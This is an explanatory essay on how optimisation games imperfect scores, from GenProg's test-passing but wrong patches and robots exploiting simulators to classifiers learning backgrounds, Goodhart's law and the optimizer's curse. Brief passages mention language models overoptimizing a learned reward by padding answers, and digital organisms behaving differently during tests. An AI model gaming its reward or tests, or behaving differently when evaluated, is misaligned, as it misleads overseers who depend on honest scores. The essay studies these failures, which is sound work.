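GenProg takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and evolves a change, or patch, that makes it pass them all. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how it works:

1. GenProg runs the tests and notes which parts of the program execute when a test fails. It concentrates its changes there.
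2. It creates a population of random patches. Each one deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who made a mistake in one place probably got it right in another.
3. It applies each patch and runs the tests. The score is a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It selects patches by score, then recombines and mutates them.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out, and trims any unnecessary changes from a successful patch.

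People usually write the tests with human programmers in mind. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A better test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

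In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so every other candidate benefited too. The experimenters could have prevented this by keeping the files where candidates couldn't change them. A third project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

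According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters in these cases eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. When researchers applied stronger tests to GenProg's main published results, the tests did not lead to proper repairs.

### Patches that pass and patches that are correct

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the patches and reran the tests for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the original tests, and correct if it removed the defect. They also examined the related systems RSRepair, which replaces the genetic search with a random one, and AE, which works through the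 possible patches without randomness.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong answer on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed, because the code that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only for an exit code of 0, which normally means the program finished without an error, and not whether the output was correct. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 wrong patches out of 155.

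The script that ran the tests for PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP, and the scoring system ran it with the newly patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore change how its own tests ran. If a patch made the script crash, the scoring system still recorded a pass, because it discarded the part of the result that would have shown the crash. Only 29 of the 196 patches reported for PHP were plausible.

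Of the 110 plausible patches, 105 were incorrect. For each of these, Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposed the remaining defect. 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Suppose a program's safety check sometimes rejects valid input. If the tests include a valid input that the check wrongly rejects, but no dangerous input that it should reject, then deleting the check passes every test. One such patch reopened an old security hole in libtiff that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Others left programs unable to do ordinary jobs.

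Qi and colleagues then corrected the scoring code, added their new tests, and repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests to expose these, another round of runs produced no patches.

This failure has two plausible explanations. The first is that GenProg can only delete code or reuse code already in the program, so the correct patch may not be among the possibilities. SPR, a later system that can make different changes, could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could reach only three of those patches. The second is the score. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a patch got credit only if it made the program pass that test. This is close to an all-or-nothing score, which gives a search no guidance, and RSRepair's random search reportedly found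 patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

The researchers also built a simple system for comparison, Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. Most of GenProg's apparent success therefore required neither recombination nor new code.

Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of the four researchers, had also developed SPR, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they published their new tests, so others can check most of the verdicts. More importantly, the figures describe only one benchmark, and its scoring code was unusually poor. Of its 105 "defects", 36 were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs.

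### What held-out tests revealed

Smith and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, who had helped develop GenProg, studied the same problem with much better tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs written by students in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment. The researchers produced most of the other by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a program, on a model solution. GenProg could use one set during its search, and the researchers held back the other to judge the result.

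Using the instructor's tests, GenProg produced a patch for 466 of 778 faulty programs. All these patches passed the tests used in the search, but the median patch passed only 75.0 per cent of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. This is called overfitting, which means that a patch suits the particular tests but not the task they are meant to check. Patches overfitted less when the search used more of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was more likely to break something than to fix the program.

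One assignment asked for the median of three numbers, and a student's program passed six of the instructor's seven tests. In this case GenProg used the KLEE tests for its search, and the researchers held back the instructor's. One of GenProg's patches added a rule that if the second number is smaller than the first, the answer is the third. Only one KLEE test had a second number smaller than the first, (2, 0, 1), and its median is the third number, so the patch passed all six KLEE tests. But for (6, 2, 8) the patched program returned 8 instead of 6, and it passed only five of the instructor's tests, one fewer than before.

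The students overfitted as well. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, and their final versions did not pass significantly more of the held-out tests than GenProg's patches did. But novices working on programs of about 20 lines set a low standard, and Smith and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large programs. The results don't conflict with the much harsher findings of Qi and colleagues, because the two studies count different things. A patch that passes 75 per cent of held-out tests is still incorrect.

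Since then, researchers have had good reason to judge repair systems by evidence not used in the search, such as separate tests or human review of the patch. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, by Motwani, Soto and colleagues, extended the study of overfitting to defects in real Java programs and examined four methods, including GenProg. Yang (2017) describes Opad, a tool that generates extra inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors. It filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches from several systems, including GenProg, but missed the other quarter. The critique by Qi and colleagues is now well established, and ISSTA, a software testing conference, featured it in its Most Influential Paper talk in June 2025.

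### The reality gap

For a robot, the held-out test is the real world. The reality gap is the drop in performance when a solution found in simulation is used in the physical world. Candidates that rely on a fault in the simulator contribute to this gap, as do ordinary inaccuracies, such as a simulated motor that responds faster than the real one.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey made an early attempt to measure how well behaviour evolved in simulation carries over to a real robot. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across whose eight infrared sensors could also measure ambient light, and fitted their simulator's equations to many readings from the real robot. An evolutionary run of 1,000 evaluations, each with two 20-second trials, would have taken about 11 hours of driving, but a workstation simulated it in 40 minutes to an hour.

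The experimenters evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For obstacle avoidance, the score was

$$F = V\left(1-\sqrt{D}\right),$$

where *V* is the normalised sum of the wheel speeds, and *D* measures how much more the robot turns one way than the other. The formula doesn't mention obstacles, but in a cluttered arena a robot can't keep moving fast without avoiding them. For the lamp, the score rose as the robot spent more time close to it.

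The simulator added random noise to the sensors and motors at one of three levels: none, the level measured on the real robot, or twice that level. With five runs for each task and level, there were 30 runs in all. The experimenters then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera and gave each one a mark out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The averages were:

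| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Approaching the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Some of the poor matches between the simulator and the real robot had a clear cause. In the simulator without noise, one network steered the robot round the arena indefinitely by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this course. The network did not respond to obstacles on one side, and the robot ran into them.

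Too much noise could also mislead the search. One network trained to approach the lamp used a sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to drive it forward. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations sometimes pushed both readings high enough, and the robot reached the lamp. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, made very slow progress and sometimes backed into the wall. The experimenters gave it 2 out of 10. The network had come to rely on the extra noise in the simulator, which nobody had intended to help the robot move.

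The marks are weaker evidence than these two cases. The experimenters assigned them by eye, and the groups had only five networks each and overlapped considerably. The marks also measure resemblance rather than lost performance, and a robot could behave differently in reality and still do its job. The Khepera was also an easy case, because its motors were extremely accurate and its surroundings were simple. Even so, Jakobi and colleagues showed that a careful simulator could produce controllers that worked on a real robot, at a time when some roboticists thought simulation was a dead end. They expected the approach to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex, and thought those cases would still require evolution on physical robots.

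## When does a classifier learn the background instead of the object?

A search can also go wrong when the pictures are real, the labels are correct and the scoring has no fault. A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier can score well by recognising grass.

Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, half of cows and half of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 of the camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gives the right answer for 950 pictures. A second rule uses only the animal's shape, and it gets a tenth of the pictures wrong because some animals are far away or half hidden. A fitness function that counts correct answers will score the background rule higher.

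| Rule | Training pictures (950 of 1,000 backgrounds match) | Balanced backgrounds (500 match) | Reversed backgrounds (50 match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Animal's shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Under roulette-wheel selection, the ratio of copies of the background rule to copies of the shape rule grows by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.056, every generation. If the two start in equal numbers, and we ignore mutation, crossover and chance, the background rule will outnumber the shape rule by ten to one after 43 generations. Testing both on fresh pictures from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because about 95 per cent of those backgrounds would match too.

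The search keeps the background rule whenever the share of matching pictures is higher than the accuracy of the best object rule in the population. With 850 matching pictures instead of 950, the same search would have kept the shape rule. So the result depends on how people collected the pictures and how hard the object is to recognise, as well as on the algorithm.

### Evolved robots with cameras

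Inman Harvey, whose theory of uniform populations Thompson used to explain his circuit, had earlier helped evolve a robot that could tell a triangle from a rectangle. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes the robot as a small cylinder that hung from a moving frame, so that a computer could track its position and return it to the start after each trial. Its camera produced a 64-by-64-pixel image, but a controller received at most three numbers from it. Each number was the average brightness of a circular patch, on a scale from 0 to 15. The genetic algorithm chose the size and position of the patches together with the wiring of a small neural network.

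The experimenters fixed a white paper rectangle and a white paper triangle to a dark wall, each 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high. A robot scored more the closer it came to the triangle, with triple credit at short range, and lost points for coming close to the rectangle. The search had a population of 30 and began with controllers that could already approach a single target. After about 15 generations, the best robots went to the triangle from all four starting positions.

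The best controller used only two of its three patches. It drove the robot straight when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and otherwise turned it. The robot often headed for the edge of the rectangle, but as it came closer, white paper filled both patches and it turned away. When it approached the triangle, patch 1 sometimes became bright too. Because of the patches' positions, a slight turn then made patch 1 dark again while patch 2 stayed bright, so the robot kept going.

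This controller did use the object, since its cue came from the paper and not the wall. But its rule separated one upright triangle from one rectangle, which is much less than recognising triangles. Harvey and colleagues started it from many positions near the far wall, but they don't report turning the triangle upside down, changing its size or swapping the two sheets. *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines* (Cliff and Noble, 1997) discusses how hard it is to identify internal representations in evolved vision systems. There may therefore be no clear answer to whether this robot had a concept of a triangle, but anyone with the robot could have tested it on a different triangle.

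In an earlier task, however, where the robot had to reach a single white target, several controllers relied heavily on other things visible from the usual starting points. When Harvey and colleagues started the robot elsewhere or moved the target, it tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls. Controllers that had evolved in daylight also worked badly at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Each evaluation lasted only about three minutes, so the light hardly changed during it.

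A solution can evidently make some use of the background and still be robust. The best controller for the single target also used features of the room, which helped it find the target quickly. But it could still find smaller targets, targets of other shapes and targets in new places, and it could follow a white cylinder that the experimenters pushed around the floor.

### Networks that ignored the food

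Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune found a different kind of cue in the order of the examples. They were studying how a neural network can learn something new without losing what it already knows. Their simulated agents met a series of edible and poisonous objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The experimenters randomly changed which objects were edible from one generation to the next, so evolution couldn't build the answers into the network and each agent would have to learn them during its own life.

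The search nevertheless produced high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agent sensed. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by their colour. The networks scored well because food and poison always alternated. Once an agent knew whether one object was food or poison, it could get all the others right by switching between eating and not eating. In a random order, the same habit would be right only half the time. The experimenters solved the problem by randomising the order.

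### A driving test for evolved and gradient-trained networks

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) reports tests of evolved and gradient-trained networks in changed scenery, although the networks controlled a car and didn't label pictures. In the video game used, CarRacing, a car earns up to 1,000 points for covering a track and loses 0.1 for every time step. An average of 900 over 100 drives counts as solving the game. After training the networks, the experimenters changed the colours of the road and grass, added black bars at the sides of the screen, or placed a red blob in the background. They tested the networks on these changes without further training.

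| How the network was trained | Original game | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO, a gradient-based method | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Evolution, with a filter on what the controller sees | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

With the new colours, the score of the genetic algorithm's network fell by 49 per cent and that of the gradient-trained network by 42 per cent. This suggests that evolving a network doesn't protect it against depending on the scenery. The results aren't enough to rank the two methods, because the scores varied widely from drive to drive and the networks had very different designs, with about 4.7 million adjustable weights in the evolved network and 0.4 million in the gradient-trained one.

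The third network divided the screen into 529 overlapping patches, selected the ten it rated most important, and passed only their positions to its controller. It did better because the colour of the grass could then affect the steering only by changing which patches it selected. But when the experimenters added a second road beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove on the added road. When they replaced the grass with random noise, the network selected patches of noise and scored −58.

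*A Recent Survey on the Applications of Genetic Programming in Image Processing* (2019) covers many evolved image classifiers, but published tests of whether such classifiers rely on backgrounds are hard to find. There is good reason to expect that they can, because the arithmetic of the cows and camels applies to any method that keeps whatever labels the most training pictures correctly. That doesn't show how often it happens in practice, since an evolved classifier may be much smaller than a modern neural network, or may work from features that a person has chosen.

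### Tanks, huskies and wolves

Far more evidence comes from classifiers trained by gradient descent, though the best-known example probably never happened. In the story, the army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but it learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions published since the early 1990s and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and the cue the network learned, which may be clouds, the angle of the shadows or the film processing.

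The tank story probably began with a question from an audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk, around the early 1960s, about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on detecting tanks in aerial photographs at about that time, and they were already interested in a processing step that removes overall brightness. If the talk was about their network, Fredkin's guess may well have been wrong.

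The husky and wolf experiment is real, but people often misreport it. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, as they intended. As *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out, they wanted a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, 25 did. The experiment is good evidence that such explanations help people, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier learns the background when nobody arranges it.

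### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested this with camera-trap pictures, which nobody composes. A camera trap takes pictures when it detects heat or movement, and its background barely changes because it stays in one place. The researchers used 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras and tested it on pictures those cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. They repeated the experiment with every picture cropped to a box around the animal.

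| Wrong labels | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Pictures cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The cameras had recorded different mixtures of species, so a familiar rock or bush could help identify the animal. That clue is worthless at a new camera, where the error rate for whole pictures more than doubled. The familiar and new cameras had a similar mixture of animals overall, so Beery and colleagues doubt that a change in species explains the increase.

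Cropping the pictures removed most of the background and more than halved the errors, but the error rate still more than doubled at the new cameras. A box around an animal still contains some of the ground, and the lighting, type of camera and viewing angle also change from place to place. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that classifiers can fail in new places, but weaker evidence that the background is the main reason. Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with photographs from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

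### Hospitals and birds

A medical image can contain traces of where it was taken, even though it has no scenery. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured performance as the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. A network trained on both collections achieved 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

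On the combined collection, a program could score about 0.86 by ranking every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify a picture's source almost perfectly, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital in this way, but training would have strongly favored doing so. Performance at outside hospitals was significantly worse in only three of their five comparisons.

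The Waterbirds dataset, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made for a 2020 paper, resembles the example of the cows and camels. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, so that the background matched the type of bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures. Only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way was right about 97 per cent of the time on average, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training pictures, but only about 60 per cent of the time on the worst combination. A rule that used only the background would have scored close to zero there, so the network had also learned something about the birds.

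### ImageNet backgrounds

Waterbirds is an artificial puzzle with two classes. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that many researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took pictures from it and grouped them into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. They separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the share of correct answers was:

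| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained only on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues compared the two kinds of pasted picture with each other because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which can confuse a network whatever the background. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing the original pictures with the random backgrounds would give a drop of about 20 points, but some of that could come from the rough edges. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the drop. Finer classes and more pictures each made only a small difference.

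They also looked for the worst possible background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. This figure assumes an opponent who can choose from a large stock of backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to ordinary errors. No single insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for more than 52 per cent of the non-insect objects.

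By another of their measures, the network needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the pictures. They counted a picture if the network recognised the object in the original but not when it was pasted onto a random background. The true share is probably lower, because the new background or the pasting itself may have misled the network.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also better at classifying images from the background alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background changed. These findings are compatible because a network can extract more information from a background and still rely on it less when the object is clear.

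### Current vision models

Newer models still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. They pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and varied how closely the object was related to the class that the background came from. To measure this, they used the list of weights $u_i$ that a trained classifier holds for each class *i*:

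$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

*D* is small if the classifier uses similar features to recognise the two classes. The researchers rescaled *D* and averaged it over ten classifiers. For every model, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairs.

The backgrounds alone were informative. With the object removed, six representative models still predicted its class correctly from 1,000 classes 13.3 per cent of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. The method may explain some of this, because a program had filled the hole left by the object. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs for fear that one might, for example, paint an insect into the gap in a flower. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which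 reduces the risk but may not remove it.

The steady decline appears when classifiers define the distance, but distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's handling of text produce different curves. So a background that people consider unrelated to the object may not be the most harmful one. With some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, recognition even became easier as the distance grew.

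The researchers also looked inside one model, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines the results. Sometimes its final answer was wrong even though many patches indicated the right object. Giving more weight to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures the researchers had used to develop the method. So these models make at least some of their errors even though they have detected the object.

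Accuracy alone is a crude measure of how much a classifier relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 versions of CLIP, points out that accuracy doesn't separate reliance on the background from confusion between similar classes. A model that mistakes one breed of dog for another on an unusual background might have made the same mistake on any background.

Researchers have found other cues outside the object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) identifies ImageNet pictures in which the influential patches lie on a watermark, and finds that the training method affects how much a model relies on such features. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that language models that accept pictures often confuse an object's colour with the colour behind it. One of its tests uses only a single character on a coloured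 background.

In these models, the misleading cue can also come from language. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes how the language model's learned associations can override the picture. For instance, a model might describe a blue banana as yellow. Changing the background wouldn't reveal this problem, so researchers test for it with pictures that contradict those associations.

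### When is the background good evidence?

Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which sorts rules by when they work. A program that overfits, by memorising the 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, works only on those pictures. The background rule is a shortcut because it also works on new pictures from the same source but fails when the surroundings change. The shape rule works even then. Versions of the tank story often confuse overfitting with shortcuts, since in some the network fails on photographs from the original collection and in others it fails only on new ones.

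Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

A reasonable objection is that the background is often legitimate evidence. People use it as well, especially when an object is blurred or far away, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this can be useful. The original example can be extended to show how useful. Suppose the animal is clear in half the pictures, where the shape rule is always right, and unclear in the other half, where it is right 80 per cent of the time. Its average is still 90 per cent. A third rule uses the shape when the animal is clear and the background when it isn't. If backgrounds match equally often in both halves, it scores

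$$\tfrac12\times 100\% + \tfrac12\times 95\% = 97.5\%,$$

which is better than either rule alone. With balanced backgrounds it scores 75 per cent, and with reversed backgrounds 52.5 per cent. It is the best of the three rules for a camera that will stay on the same farms, and a poor choice for one that will travel.

The objection is therefore right that using the background isn't a fault in itself. It does harm if the link between background and label doesn't hold where people use the classifier, and the training score doesn't measure that. In the X-ray example, the hospital did predict pneumonia, but knowing which hospital a patient is in doesn't tell a doctor what is in that patient's lungs.

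The seriousness of the errors matters as well. The pure background rule is wrong about every cow on sand, however well it does on average. That could be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a car that has to recognise a cow on a beach road. Methods that make classifiers depend less on backgrounds, such as training on images with shuffled backgrounds, can also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

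### Pictures evolved to satisfy a classifier

A classifier can also evaluate images produced by evolutionary search. *Evolving Figurative Images Using Expression-Based Evolutionary Art* (2014) describes a system that used genetic programming to breed images until a detector classified them as faces, lips or leaves. The purpose was artistic, so an image that passed the detector in an unexpected way could be a success.

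Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used the same idea to test classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). The networks had been trained by gradient descent, and only the pictures evolved. A picture's score was the network's confidence that the picture belonged to a given class. The researchers used MAP-Elites, the method that produced the elbow-walking robot, with one cell for each class. A picture bred for one class could replace the picture in another class's cell if it scored higher there.

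Evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce meaningless patterns that a handwritten-digit network labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. With the harder ImageNet classes, pictures evolved one pixel at a time mostly got low scores, but pictures drawn by evolved formulas, which produced regular patterns, reached a median confidence of about 88 per cent. People couldn't recognise the objects in most of these pictures, but once they knew the label they could sometimes see a connection. The picture for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white.

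A simplified classifier with two classes shows how a meaningless picture can get such a high score. Suppose it adds up the evidence for "starfish" into a number *s* and reports the confidence

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

If a typical photograph of a starfish gives *s* = 3, the confidence is 95 per cent. A pattern that repeats the same cues until *s* = 9 gets 99.99 per cent, although it looks less like a starfish than the photograph. The classifier learned to tell starfish from other things in photographs, but it never had to reject a page of orange and blue stripes. Many of the evolved pictures repeated a pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence, which fits this explanation.

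Many of the pictures also fooled a second network with the same design but different random starting weights. Their cues therefore worked on more than one network, whereas Thompson's circuit was suited to one patch of silicon.

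## Why is a high score not proof that the problem was solved?

A pattern of orange and blue stripes can get a higher score for "starfish" than a photograph of a starfish. This is an extreme case of a general problem. Whenever people choose the best of many candidates by an imperfect score, the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, even if the score is right on average for every candidate.

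### Choosing the best also chooses the luckiest

Suppose a candidate's score *S* is its true quality *Q* plus an error *E* that has nothing to do with quality:

$$S = Q + E.$$

Let *Q* and *E* both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *S* then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

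Half of that score is error. *Q* and *E* have the same distribution and count equally towards the total, so on average each contributes 2.3. More generally, if the error has variance *σ²*, the expected quality of a candidate with score *s* is

$$E[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

With an error half as large (*σ* = 0.5), 80 per cent of a high score would be real.

Selection still helps. The winner's quality averages 2.3, compared with 0 for a random candidate and 3.24 for the best one available. If the winner is scored again and the error is new each time, the second score will average only 2.3. But if the error comes from a lasting property of the candidate, such as a movement that triggers a fault in the simulator, the second score will be as high as the first.

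People who choose between investments or projects have the same problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one, where it averages zero.

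With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54. It is smaller when some options really are better than others. If three options are one standard deviation apart, people pick the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. It is also smaller when the estimates have errors in common. For example, a simulator that makes every robot seem 10 per cent too fast still ranks the robots correctly.

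Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what was known beforehand, which lowers high estimates. This can change which candidate is chosen. A candidate that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 2. One that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.4, so it is the better choice. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know which probabilities to use. This is especially hard for exploits, since nobody can estimate the size of a fault they haven't thought of.

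### Rare exploits

An exploit is an unusual kind of error, because it is zero for almost every candidate and very large for a few. If one candidate in 10,000 has an exploit, the probability that *n* random candidates include at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n.$$

This is about 10 per cent for 1,000 candidates and 99.995 per cent for 100,000.

Selection then spreads the exploit. Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 has it and scores twice as high as each of the others. Under roulette-wheel selection, that candidate gets two copies on average, but it has a 14 per cent chance of getting none, in which case the exploit disappears. If the exploit survives and spreads at the expected rate, the ratio of candidates with it to those without it doubles every generation, and those with it are in the majority after ten.

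The table below compares two imperfect scores. One has the normal error described above. The other is exactly right, except that one candidate in 10,000 gets ten extra points regardless of its quality. The figures are averages for the highest-scoring candidate.

| Random candidates | Normal error: score | Normal error: true quality | Rare exploit: score | Rare exploit: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
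| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The score with the rare exploit is the better one for a small search, but as the search grows from 1,000 candidates to 100,000, the winner's score triples and its quality halves. This score also looks much more accurate than the other, with a correlation with true quality of 0.995 compared with 0.71. A designer who checked 1,000 random candidates by hand would find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. Quality recovers at a million candidates only because about 100 of them have the exploit, and the search picks the best of those. If the exploit made a candidate worthless, as with the sorting program that always returned an empty list, quality would not recover.

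A genetic algorithm builds new candidates mostly from those that scored well, so how rare an exploit is among all candidates is a poor guide to how soon the algorithm will find it. It can find a very rare exploit quickly if each step towards it raises the score, as each extra bit of height did for the creatures that fell over, but it may never find a more common one if the steps towards it lower the score.

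### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out in 2018.

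| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes some error, so selection favours error as well as quality | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The score matches quality for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones | The model of atomic forces that favoured putting every carbon atom at one point |
| Causal | The score and quality have a common cause, so raising the score alone doesn't raise quality | Padding an answer because informative answers tend to be long |
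| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the score | A seller who buys fake reviews |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which considers the regressional form the easiest to deal with because one can correct for it much as Smith and Winkler do. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since the score may work well until the search suddenly reaches candidates of a new kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the source of the example of long answers, studied language models trained to please a learned score. It expected no adversarial effects because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately. The candidates in a genetic algorithm have no aims, but selection can produce much the same result as deliberate manipulation. Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves during the test without intending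 to deceive.

We can't tell from these categories when more search stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on how often very large errors occur. They also modeled the score as true quality plus independent error, and examined how quality changes as one selects a smaller and smaller fraction of top scorers.

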